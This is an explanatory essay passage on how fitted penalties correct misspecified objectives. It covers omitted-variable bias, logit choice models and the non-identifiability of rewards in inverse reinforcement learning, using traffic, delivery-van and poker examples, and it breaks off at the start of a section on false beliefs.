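# Correcting a misspecified objective with penalties fitted to observed behaviour

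## How a missing factor misleads predictions, and what a fitted penalty does

A common way to predict what someone will do is to assume a goal and work out how they would pursue it. Traffic planners assume that drivers want short trips. Economists assume that a household buying a car weighs its price against its usefulness. The driver and the household are *agents*, the general word for whoever or whatever makes the choice, which could also be a computer program. Forecasters can't look up an agent's real goal, so they write down a stand-in, called a *proxy objective*.

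Proxy objectives leave out some of the things that affect an agent's choices, which are called *omitted factors*. For example, a proxy based only on trip length ignores that a driver may also dislike dark roads or tolls. An omitted factor often pushes choices in only one direction, and the predictions are then wrong in the same way every time, such as by always putting too many drivers on the dark road. A factor that pushed choices in different directions at different times would do little harm.

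The usual repair is to keep the proxy objective and add a term to it. The forecaster sets the size of this term so that the predictions match what agents have actually chosen. The term is called a *fitted penalty*, although its size can come out positive, which makes it a bonus. The repair is easy and almost always improves the fit to past data, but it can mislead predictions when the missing factor later changes.

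### Two roads

Suppose two roads lead from a suburb into town. The fast road takes 20 minutes and has no street lights, while the slow road takes 24 minutes and is lit all the way. A planner uses travel time as the proxy objective and values each minute at −0.5, so the fast road is worth −10 and the slow road −12.

Those values predict nothing until the planner adds a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how preferences turn into actions. Perfect optimality is the simplest: everyone takes the better road. Real drivers never agree that well, so planners mostly use *logit choice*, a noisy rule under which people pick better options more often, but not always:

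$$P(\text{fast}) = \frac{e^{V_{\text{fast}}}}{e^{V_{\text{fast}}} + e^{V_{\text{slow}}}}$$

Here $V$ is the value of a road and $P$ is the share of drivers who take it. The odds of a driver taking one road over the other are the exponential of the difference in their values. The fast road's value is higher by 2, so the odds in its favour are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, and the planner predicts that 88% of drivers will take it.

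The formula rests on the assumption that each option's value has a random part that follows the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve (tfresource, *Chapter 4 The Multinomial Logit Model*). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to infer preferences from behaviour. They find that the two fields use the same formula but explain the random part differently. Economists assume that each driver takes the road that is best for him, for reasons the planner cannot see, such as an errand on the way. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent has a direct taste for varying its choices. Both explanations give exactly the same probabilities.

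Now the planner counts cars, and 27% of them are on the fast road. The prediction was 61 percentage points too high.

### Re-tuning the weight on time

The planner's model has only one number to adjust, the value of a minute. For the model to predict 27%, the fast road has to be worth 1 less than the slow road, not 2 more. Because the fast road is four minutes shorter, the value of a minute would have to be *plus* 0.25.

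So the model fits perfectly, but it implies that drivers prefer longer trips. Suppose the town widens the fast road and cuts the trip to 10 minutes, while the slow road stays at 24. The re-tuned model predicts that use of the fast road will fall to 3%, because in the model a shorter trip makes a road less attractive.

Statisticians have long had a formula for this kind of error. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits it to William Cochran in 1938, with a special case in R. A. Fisher's work of 1925; economists know it as the *omitted-variable bias* formula. Suppose that the truth is

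$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \beta_2 Z + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is the factor in the model, $Z$ is the omitted factor, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are their true weights, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is noise. An analyst who has no data on $Z$ fits $Y$ to $X$ alone and gets some other weight on $X$; call it $\beta_1^s$, with an $s$ for "short". The two are related by

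$$\beta_1^s = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\delta_1$$

The coefficient $\delta_1$ is the slope from a separate regression of $Z$ on $X$, which measures how much the omitted factor tends to change when $X$ goes up by one. The bias is the product $\beta_2\delta_1$, so its sign is the sign of $\beta_2$ times the sign of $\delta_1$ (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). There is no bias if the omitted factor has no effect on the outcome or does not move with $X$.

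The formula exactly reproduces the weight fitted to the two roads. Let $Y$ be the value of a road, $X$ its minutes and $Z$ darkness, 1 for the unlit road and 0 for the lit one. The true weight on a minute is −0.5. Darkness lowers a road's value by 3 units (the next step explains why), so $\beta_2 = -3$. Darkness falls from 1 to 0 over the 4 minutes between the 20-minute road and the 24-minute road, so $\delta_1 = -0.25$ per minute. The bias is $(-3)\times(-0.25) = +0.75$, which changes the weight on a minute from −0.5 to 0.25. Extra minutes look attractive because the longer road is the lit one.

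It is not unusual for an omitted factor to reverse the sign of a fitted weight rather than merely shrink it. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) treats this as a form of Simpson's paradox and simulates a case in which two quantities rise together within each of two groups, but one falls as the other rises once the groups are pooled. Economists often report how strong omitted factors would have to be, relative to the measured ones, to eliminate a result. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, show that on the most popular measure of this, "Oster's delta", it can take far less to reverse a result than to bring it to exactly zero. In their reanalysis of data on social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, delta has to reach a magnitude of 32 before a zero effect fits the data, but an effect of the opposite sign fits from 0.586.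 This gap is partly due to the measure itself, which can allow several effects for the same value of delta.

### Fitting a penalty

The better repair keeps the value of a minute at −0.5 and adds a separate penalty for the fast road. The fast road must end up worth 1 less than the slow one, which requires a penalty of 3. This is equivalent to six extra minutes, so drivers treat the 20-minute unlit road as if it took 26 minutes. With that penalty, the logit formula gives 27%.

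With two roads and one unknown, anyone can find the six minutes by hand. With thousands of drivers and dozens of roads the standard method is *maximum likelihood*. The analyst tries a size for the penalty, asks what probability the model then gives to each choice that a driver really made, multiplies those probabilities together, and keeps the size for which the product is largest. In symbols:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_c(a_i \mid s_i)$$

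The fitted penalty $\hat{c}$ is the value of $c$ that maximizes the product of the probabilities $P_c(a_i \mid s_i)$, where $a_i$ is the road driver $i$ took, $s_i$ is the situation driver $i$ faced (which roads, how many minutes), and $P_c$ is the logit probability when the penalty is $c$. The predicted share of drivers on the fast road is 88% with a penalty of zero minutes, 62% with three, 27% with six, and 8% with nine. If 27 drivers in 100 took the fast road, the fitted penalty is six minutes. The product includes only choices already made, so how well a penalty predicts other choices doesn't affect the fit.

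Travel modellers have fitted penalties like this for half a century. They call them *alternative-specific constants*, and each one is a number added to the value of one option. Only differences in value affect choices, so a model needs one fewer constant than it has options, as the manual for the statistics package Stata explains. With two roads, one constant is enough, so a six-minute penalty on the dark road predicts the same choices as a six-minute bonus on the lit one.

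Some modellers in the 1970s left the constants out, on the grounds that their other variables described the options well enough. Tardiff (1978), in *The Use of Alternative Specific Constants in Choice Modeling*, showed that omitting constants that belong in a logit model generally makes the other weights wrong, however much data the analyst has. Unneeded constants come out at zero in a large sample, though he conceded that they may do some harm in a small one. In one of his made-up examples, 10% of men and 10% of women ride the bus. A model with a constant correctly shows no effect of sex. A model without one always predicts 50% for men, and can predict 10% for women only by assigning a large, false effect to being female.

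Tardiff also had real data, from 217 people in Santa Monica and West Los Angeles in late 1973, on whether they had taken a bus in the past month. When he dropped the constant, the weight on car ownership grew from −1.43 to −1.89, the weight on occupation lost its statistical significance, and the weight on sex changed sign, though it was too uncertain to mean much either way. The log-likelihood only went from −99.4 to −101.0, so an analyst who judged the two models by fit would have called them about equal. Tardiff found that in a logit model with several variables, unlike in the linear formula, it is impossible to say in advance whether a given weight will move towards zero or away from it.

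All this makes a strong case for adding the term, but not for adding every term one can think of. *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)* (2017) warns travel modellers that a variable's correlation with those already in the model does not always justify including it. In M-bias, for instance, the extra variable is a joint effect of two unrecorded causes, and including it introduces an error.

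### What do the six minutes stand for?

The planner's model now reproduces the traffic count, but the count is a single number, and several quite different assumptions about drivers would reproduce it. The six minutes may be a fixed dislike of driving in the dark. The dislike may instead grow with time spent in the dark, in which case the six minutes are 30% of a 20-minute trip. Or darkness may be irrelevant, and drivers may be avoiding a toll on the fast road. The re-tuned weight, though absurd, fits the count equally well.

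These beliefs part ways once something changes. The table gives the share of drivers that each one predicts for the fast road.

| What explains the 27% | Today | Lights go up on the fast road | Trips shrink to 10 and 14 minutes | Fast road cut to 10 minutes, slow road still 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness, a fixed 6 minutes | 27% | 88% | 27% | 98% |
| Darkness, 30% of travel time | 27% | 88% | 62% | over 99% |
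| A toll worth 6 minutes | 27% | 27% | 27% | 98% |
| No penalty; drivers like long trips | 27% | 27% | 27% | 3% |

A town deciding whether to pay for street lights needs to know whether they will move 61% of the traffic or none of it, and neither the fitted model nor counting more cars can settle that. The planner could fit the penalty to half of the drivers and check it on the other half, a common and sensible precaution against flukes, but all four rows would pass. A *changed-setting test*, which checks the fitted model on a situation that differs from the one that produced the data, can separate them if the change is the right one. Shrinking both trips by ten minutes shows that the second row is wrong but does not separate the other three.

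Steinhardt and Evans, writing in the AI Alignment Forum's series on how machines might learn human values, describe the same problem for behaviour that unfolds over time. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that has the goal right but makes a few small mistakes about how the work leads to it can easily score lower. If a short-cut to the goal then appears, the high-scoring model wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a large error about what an agent wants may reduce predictive accuracy very little, so accuracy on past behaviour is weak evidence that a model has those wants right. Rawat and Rust make the corresponding point that an economic model with a wrong assumption about rewards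 can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what happens after a change. Mathematicians have worked out the size of the set of equally good explanations, which is very large.

The problem is clearest with new options, because a constant fitted to old options has no obvious value for a new one. Say the town opens a third road, unlit, 22 minutes long. If the six-minute penalty is about darkness, it also applies to the new road, and 9% of drivers will use it. If the penalty is about a toll on the old road, it doesn't apply, and 67% will. Some of Tardiff's contemporaries concluded that a model meant for new places or new options should have no constants. Tardiff thought this gave up too much, because the remaining weights would then be wrong. He suggested treating a large constant as a sign that people respond to something about the option that is not yet in the theory. That seems right,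 since the six minutes measure only how much is missing, and the planner has to find out what it is by other means, such as driving down the road at night.

### Predicting an agent and training one

So far the planner has wanted a forecast, but people also repair objectives to give them to a machine. Rawat and Rust count this difference in purpose among the main differences between the two fields they survey, along with the methods of calculation and inference. Economists mostly want to know how people will respond to a change such as a new tax. Rawat and Rust cite a model of the Danish car market, fitted to behaviour under some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used it to predict what would happen if Denmark taxed cars less and fuel more. In the model, most Danes were better off and carbon emissions fell. Machine-learning researchers mostly want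 to train an agent that does what people want, as when Google used records of trips to improve the routes its maps recommend.

In the second field, a *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent is supposed to seek a high total. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. The omitted factor is a problem here, as it is in traffic planning, but the consequences differ.

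Under the repaired objective, the lit road is worth slightly more than the dark one, so a self-driving car that maximises it will take the lit road on every trip, whereas human drivers take it on 73% of trips. A worse problem arises if people avoid the fast road because of a false rumour that it floods. A six-minute penalty on that road will predict their choices very well for as long as the rumour lasts, but a car that uses the penalty will take passengers the long way round to avoid floods that don't happen.

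Steinhardt and Evans have a harder example, a smoker called Bob who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. Perhaps he is in denial about his health, or is sure that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across many changed settings. It is still a bad theory to give to a machine meant to help Bob, because the machine should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. Testing a theory in changed settings can therefore be enough for forecasting but not for training an assistant. Steinhardt and Evans do not claim to know what would be enough. They mention the proposal to count only the choices people make after real reflection, but regard turning it into a working method as an open problem.

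Both uses are easier when the agent is a driver, because the planner can look at the road, ask people, or put up lights for a month. But a *learned agent* is a system whose behaviour comes from training, so nobody wrote its preferences down. The omitted factor may be a preference of the agent's own that its trainers neither intended nor measured, and they may have only its past choices to go on. Anyone who relies on a fitted penalty needs to know why the predictions failed without it, and whether the penalty repairs them or only matches the data that exposed the failure. With a learned agent, they also need to know what changes when the missing factor is one of the agent's own preferences.

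## Proofs that many penalties fit the same behaviour

A single traffic count is consistent with several penalties, and for agents whose choices have later consequences, more data often can't show which one is right. Even if a forecaster has watched an agent forever, knows exactly where each action leads, and has the correct behavioural model, infinitely many rewards still fit the behaviour perfectly. Those rewards can imply different behaviour once circumstances change. Agents that depart from the model raise further problems, which have separate proofs.

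### Rewards now and rewards later

The proofs describe the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of *states*, such as the places where a driver might be, and a set of actions in each state, such as the roads leading out. Each action has a reward, and *transition probabilities* give the chance that it leads to each possible next state. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces a reward for each step it is delayed. Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats everything except the reward as known.

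An agent in such a world cares about the reward for an action and also about where the action leads. Write $V(s)$ for the total that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$. (Under logit choice, $V$ also includes a term for the random part of later choices.) The agent's choices depend only on how $Q$ differs between the actions open to it. Behaviour therefore reveals something about the sum of reward now and value later, but not how the sum divides into its two parts.

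### A junction

A driver is going home from a junction. The left road has a reward of −1.5 and leads to X, from which the rest of the trip has a reward of −3. The right road has a reward of −1 and leads to Y, from which the rest has a reward of −1. The driver does not discount future rewards, so going left is worth −4.5 in total and going right is worth −2. Under logit choice, 8% of drivers go left.

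Adding 2 to the reward for the left road makes it +0.5, and subtracting 2 from the step out of X makes it −5. The left route still totals −4.5, so the altered rewards predict exactly the same traffic. Watching drivers at X doesn't help tell the two sets of rewards apart, because there is only one way on from there. If there were several, subtracting 2 from each would leave the choice between them unchanged.

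Then the town reroutes the left road to Y. With the true rewards, left is worth −2.5 and right −2, so most drivers still go right. With the altered rewards, left is worth −0.5, so the forecaster predicts that most drivers will go left. The altered rewards still add 2 to the left road, but the −2 that used to cancel it is at X, where nobody goes any more.

A forecaster who fits penalties can easily make this mistake. Say the proxy objective is distance, and each of the four stretches has length 1. The proxy predicts an even split. From the traffic count, the forecaster can tell that the left route needs a penalty of 2.5, but not which part of the route the penalty belongs to. The table gives the share of drivers predicted for the left road under each way of assigning the penalty. A negative penalty is a bonus.

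| Where the penalty goes | Today | Left road leads to Y | Left road leads straight home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on the left road, 2 beyond X (true) | 8% | 38% | 62% |
| 2.5 on the left road | 8% | 8% | 18% |
| −1.5 on the left road, 4 beyond X | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| −1.5 on the left road, 4 beyond X, −2 on the right road, 2 beyond Y | 8% | 38% | 92% |

A forecaster could rule out the bonuses as implausible and allow penalties only on the left route. That narrows the forecast for the first rerouting, but only to between 8% and 50%.

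### Every reward that fits

The alteration at the junction follows a general recipe. Pick any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

At the junction, $h$ was 2 at X and zero elsewhere. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that changes of this kind, known as *potential-based reward shaping*, leave the best policy unchanged. Rawat and Rust list that paper alongside economists' work on the same problem, including a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. Kang proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) that the two fields' models are equivalent for repeated choices too, so results from each field apply to the other.

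Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for an agent with logit choice there are no other rewards that fit. Under logit choice, the logarithm of an action's probability, times a noise level $\lambda$, equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting the definition of $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

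where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the observed probability of the action and $v$ stands for the value function. The theorem says that $v$ can be any function of the state at all. Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward, and that reward reproduces the observed policy.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one, so behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ rewards undetermined. In a town with 1,000 junctions and three roads out of each, perfect data would supply 2,000 numbers for 3,000 unknowns. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the rewards for situations the agent never meets are also undetermined.

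Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the observed probabilities is a reward that always fits. It comes from setting $v$ to zero everywhere, which treats the agent as if it never looked ahead. At the junction, this reward therefore predicts that 8% of drivers will go left, regardless of where the left road leads.

Noise in people's choices helps the forecaster infer the reward. If a driver always took the better road and so never went left, the forecaster could not tell whether left was slightly worse or terrible. When the driver occasionally goes left, the frequency of those turns shows how much worse it is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the result that behaviour fixes the reward up to shaping depends on logit noise. Under other kinds of noise it can fail, and more rewards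 then fit the behaviour.

### Which changes are dangerous

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under logit choice all rewards that fit the observed behaviour rank all policies in the same order, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor do not change. The choice among penalties that fit therefore does not matter if the environment stays the same.

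Some changes also have the same predicted effect under every version of the reward. If the town puts a toll worth 1 on the left road, every row of the table predicts that use of the road will fall to 3%. The toll lowers each version of the reward by the same amount, and the shaping terms still cancel because the roads lead where they did before. Forecasters can therefore predict the effect of a known change in cost without knowing the true reward. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, who found classes of predictions that don't depend on which version of the reward is true.

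Penalties that fit the same behaviour can produce different behaviour when actions start to lead somewhere else. The shaping defined by Ng and his co-authors would still work after the rerouting, because it lets a reward depend on the state where the agent arrives. The 2 is then a bonus for arriving at X, and the agent no longer earns it by turning left once the left road goes elsewhere. But today every left turn arrives at X, so no amount of traffic data can distinguish a bonus for turning left from a bonus for arriving there. Skalse and Abate treat this as a second ambiguity, separate from shaping. Shaping itself causes errors when the discount factor changes, because a bonus now and a penalty later cancel only if the agent discounts the delay as before.

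They measured the damage by the distance between rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, where two rewards at distance 0 rank all policies identically. If the transition probabilities in the new environment differ from those in the data, even in a single state, some rewards that fit the data are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. These results hold for both perfect optimality and logit choice.

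The theorems are less worrying than they sound, because they concern the worst of all the rewards that fit. That reward may be bizarre, with huge bonuses and penalties that happen to cancel, and a forecaster with sensible expectations would rarely choose it. But the theorems do rule out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, so any confidence in a forecast after rerouting has to come from the forecaster's expectations.

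### What narrows the choice

The most direct remedy is to watch the same agent in a second environment. If the town reroutes the left road to Y and 38% of drivers take it, two of the four rows in the table are wrong. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward. In the never-ending problems they study, this constant does not affect the agent's choices, because the agent collects it whatever it does.

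Two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can serve instead. At the junction, a driver who gives the second stretch half weight would go left 18% of the time under the true rewards, but 38% under the third row.

But two environments can differ without being sufficiently different. The last row of the table agrees with the truth both before and after the first rerouting, and differs from it only when the left road leads straight home. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for sufficient difference that a computer can run. Each environment has one unknown value per state, so two environments with $n$ states each have $2n$ unknowns in total, and every observed action gives an equation linking them. The reward is fixed up to a constant exactly when $2n-1$ of these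 equations are independent, which leaves one degree of freedom, the constant.

A forecaster may not need to identify the reward. After the first rerouting, the two remaining rows also give the same prediction for what would happen if the *right* road led to X, so that forecast is safe even though the reward is still unknown. Rolland and colleagues give a general condition under which data from several environments are enough to predict behaviour in a new one without identifying the reward.

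They also found that no number of environments is enough when a variable, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. A driver may hate rain, but it falls whichever road he takes, so no one can tell from his choices how much he hates it. This does not matter while he cannot avoid the rain, but it would matter if someone wanted to predict whether he would move to a drier town.

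The theorems assume that the rewards are the same in both environments, which is doubtful if the second environment has different people in it or if changing the environment alters what people want. Cao and colleagues also point out that if the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

Economists can seldom run experiments such as rerouting a road, so they more often assume that they know the reward for one action, called an *anchor*, in every state. The observed probabilities then give the reward for every other action. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of readers of serialised fiction on a platform that charges for some episodes. A reader can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero. This is reasonable if whatever readers do instead is equally attractive at every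 point in the story.

Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". Suppose the forecaster at the junction assumes that the trip home from X costs 1, like the trip from Y. The model then assigns the whole penalty to the left road, reproduces today's traffic exactly, and predicts 8% after the first rerouting, when the correct figure is 38%.

Another approach is to require that rewards depend only on the state, not on the action. Rawat and Rust report a theorem by Justin Fu and colleagues that this is enough to recover the reward up to a constant if the outcome of each action is also certain. Fu's team trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. A rival method, whose learned reward depended on how the original body moved, failed completely. With the reward that Fu's method recovered, the ant learned to crawl. But the approach needs rewards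 that really do depend only on the state, and at the junction they don't, because the two roads themselves have different costs. A model that ignores this predicts an even split once both roads lead to Y.

The forecaster can also limit the reward to a short list of features, such as minutes, tolls and darkness, and fit one weight to each. Rolland and colleagues show that shorter lists make the weights easier to identify. Fitted penalties usually take this form, which is why estimation software normally returns a single answer instead of an infinite set. However, an omitted factor is not on the list, and the forecaster decides where to put the penalty that stands in for it.

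*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) presents a method that finds the features automatically and chooses the reward that needs the fewest features or changes least often over time. Simplicity is a sensible tie-breaker, but it doesn't always single out one reward. An agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A, and neither explanation is simpler.

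If none of this is available, the forecaster can still report the range of forecasts that fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose making the choice that minimises the worst error over all the rewards that fit. At the junction, with penalties only on the left route and no bonuses, the forecasts for the first rerouting run from 8% to 50%. The cautious forecast is 29%, which can be wrong by at most 21 percentage points. The size of that worst error also shows how tightly the data constrain the forecast. If it is too large, the forecaster needs more information or a less ambitious forecast.

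### A penalty or a limit

So far the omitted factor has been something the agent dislikes, but it may instead be a rule the agent has to follow. Suppose a delivery van can cross a bridge or drive round by land. The bridge saves time worth 2, so the van would cross it on 88% of trips if nothing else mattered. But the firm allows the bridge on at most 20% of trips, and the van crosses it on exactly 20%.

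A forecaster who doesn't know about the rule can fit the behaviour perfectly with a penalty of about 3.4 on the bridge, which brings the logit share down to 20%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that in a fixed environment, for every limit on an expected total, some penalty per unit produces exactly the same behaviour, provided the agent's choices are noisy in a suitable way and the limit leaves it some room. Economists call this penalty a *shadow price*.

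The correct penalty depends on the circumstances, though. Suppose roadworks lengthen the land route, so that the bridge saves time worth 4. A forecaster using the fitted penalty of 3.4 now predicts that the van will cross on 65% of trips, but the rule still holds it to 20%. The correct penalty has risen to 5.4, which the forecaster had no way of knowing. If there are no roadworks but the firm relaxes the rule to 50% of trips, the van crosses on 50%, while the forecaster still predicts 20%.

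The model can also predict too few crossings. If the bridge becomes slower than the land route by the equivalent of 2, the van will cross on 12% of trips. The limit no longer has any effect, so the correct penalty is zero, but the model still applies the fitted penalty and predicts crossings on less than 1% of trips.

For this reason, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn against ignoring limits and fitting a penalty instead. They show that a reward is reliable in new environments and under new limits only if the data determine it up to a constant, which is stricter than determining it up to shaping. A forecaster who suspects a limit can look for a change that would have changed the behaviour of an agent responding to a penalty. If the van keeps crossing the bridge on exactly 20% of trips while the time saved varies, a rule explains this much better than a dislike of bridges.

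### A correction with a flexible shape

A forecaster might hope to avoid these choices by adding a correction with no fixed form and letting the data shape it. Engineers do this with models of physical systems. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan tested the idea in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), on a simulated machine whose true behaviour they knew. The machine turns effort into work. Their model of it says that work equals efficiency times effort, and the true efficiency is 0.65. The simulated machine also has friction, which the model leaves out:

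$$\text{work} = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20}$$

Here $x$ is the effort. Fitting the frictionless model to readings at efforts from 0 to 4 gives an efficiency of about 0.57. This value is wrong because efficiency is the model's only fitted parameter, so the estimate also includes the effect of friction, and more readings make the analyst more confident in it.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added a *discrepancy term*, a smooth curve that they fitted together with the efficiency. When they gave the fit little prior knowledge about the curve beyond its smoothness, the corrected model made good predictions within the range of the readings but did not recover the efficiency. The readings determine only the sum of the two parts, so a high efficiency with a large loss fits as well as a lower efficiency with a small one. The fit recovered the true efficiency only when they added realistic prior knowledge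 of how the loss behaves, such as that it is zero when there is no effort.

Outside the range of the readings, the discrepancy curve has no data to fit. A common type of curve gradually returns to zero there, so the forecast comes from the frictionless model alone. At an effort of 6, the machine does 3.0 units of work. The model predicts 3.4 with the wrong efficiency of 0.57 and 3.9 with the correct efficiency of 0.65. An analyst who has found the right efficiency but doesn't know how friction grows will therefore make the worse forecast.

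## Proofs about agents that err, learn or hold unknown beliefs

So far the forecaster has known exactly how the agent turns preferences into actions, and has lacked only the preferences. Real forecasters rarely know this much. People misjudge risks, follow habits, put off unpleasant tasks and act on beliefs that others can't observe. If the forecaster models any of this incorrectly, the fitted penalty compensates for the mistake, so what looks like a preference may reflect the agent's error or false belief.

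### Every preference fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, habits and biases. A planner $p$ takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$. A forecaster who has seen the policy looks for a pair $(p, R)$ that satisfies $p(R) = \pi$.

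The result assumes that the forecaster already knows the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every possible situation. Watching the agent in a second environment therefore adds nothing, although it helped a great deal when the behavioural model was known. Every reward still fits the policy, and the entire proof is that any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy.

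If a driver always uses the lit road, three different accounts each explain every trip he makes. He may prefer lit roads and be good at getting what he prefers. He may prefer dark roads but be so confused that he always picks the one he likes less. Or he may have no preference and follow a habit.

The confused driver is implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't exclude him. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

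A program that produces a planner and a reward needs only a short extra instruction to produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several pairs come very close to this lower limit without revealing what the driver wants. One has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that always returns the policy. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. A third reverses the signs of that reward and that planner. Each needs only the policy and a few short instructions.

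Another pair reverses the sign of the true reward and has the planner aim for the worst outcome under that reward instead of the best. The two reversals cancel, so the policy is the same, and they add almost nothing to the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

These results hold for any programming language that can express the few basic instructions briefly. Someone could design a language specifically to give the true pair the shortest code, but they would have to know the true pair first. Including the program's running time in the measure doesn't help either.

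Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the useless pairs, in which case the razor would favour the wrong answer. They argue informally that a sensible account has to include the size of every bias, and that biases are irregular. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when a researcher argues with them. The conjecture seems plausible, but even without it, the mirror image is enough to show that the razor fails.

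### Forecasting without knowing what the agent wants

The theorem is a much smaller problem for forecasting than for understanding. All the pairs return the same complete policy, so they give the same forecast in every situation. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to general relativity and a rival theory with identical predictions. The rival may be less plausible, but a physicist could predict just as well with it.

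The difference matters to someone who wants to help the driver, because a car that maximised the mirror-image reward would take the driver down dark roads. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how bad this could be. Whatever a machine does for a person whose reward is unknown, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss that any machine could have under any reward.

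In practice, forecasters don't have the complete policy either. They have a record of behaviour on the current roads, and pairs that fit this record can give different predictions once the roads change. If lights go up on the fast road, a driver who prefers lit roads will probably switch to it, because it is now both lit and shorter. A driver who chose his road out of habit will stay on it. Forecasters therefore most need the right planner when predicting something that isn't in the record.

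### What can pin down the planner

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from behaviour alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. Even a mild assumption, such as that people choose what they like more often than what they hate, rules out the mirror image. They describe one method as a promising first try. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit an agent with systematic errors.

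Another approach is to watch people in tasks where the reward is already known. If a researcher pays drivers to reach the station as fast as possible, any detours they make are due to how they plan, not what they want. The researcher can then use this knowledge of their planning to interpret trips with unknown motives. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) develops this idea by training a model on examples of behaviour labelled with the reward behind them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the labels add information that isn't in the behaviour. The approach requires people to plan the same way in both kinds of task. For a learned agent, the labels are uncertain, because a trainer knows what the training rewarded but not what the agent came to want.

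A forecaster may also be able to look inside the agent. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. Two exactly opposite rewards could explain her call. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens.

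If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she had estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it, and human brains have no such labels. Watching Alice play a hand when she knows Bob's cards might be easier, but the observer would still have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

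### False beliefs, short-sightedness and long plans

Steinhardt and Evans discuss more ordinary errors, in which the forecaster assumes a reasonable planner but is wrong about the agent's information, biases or long-term plans.

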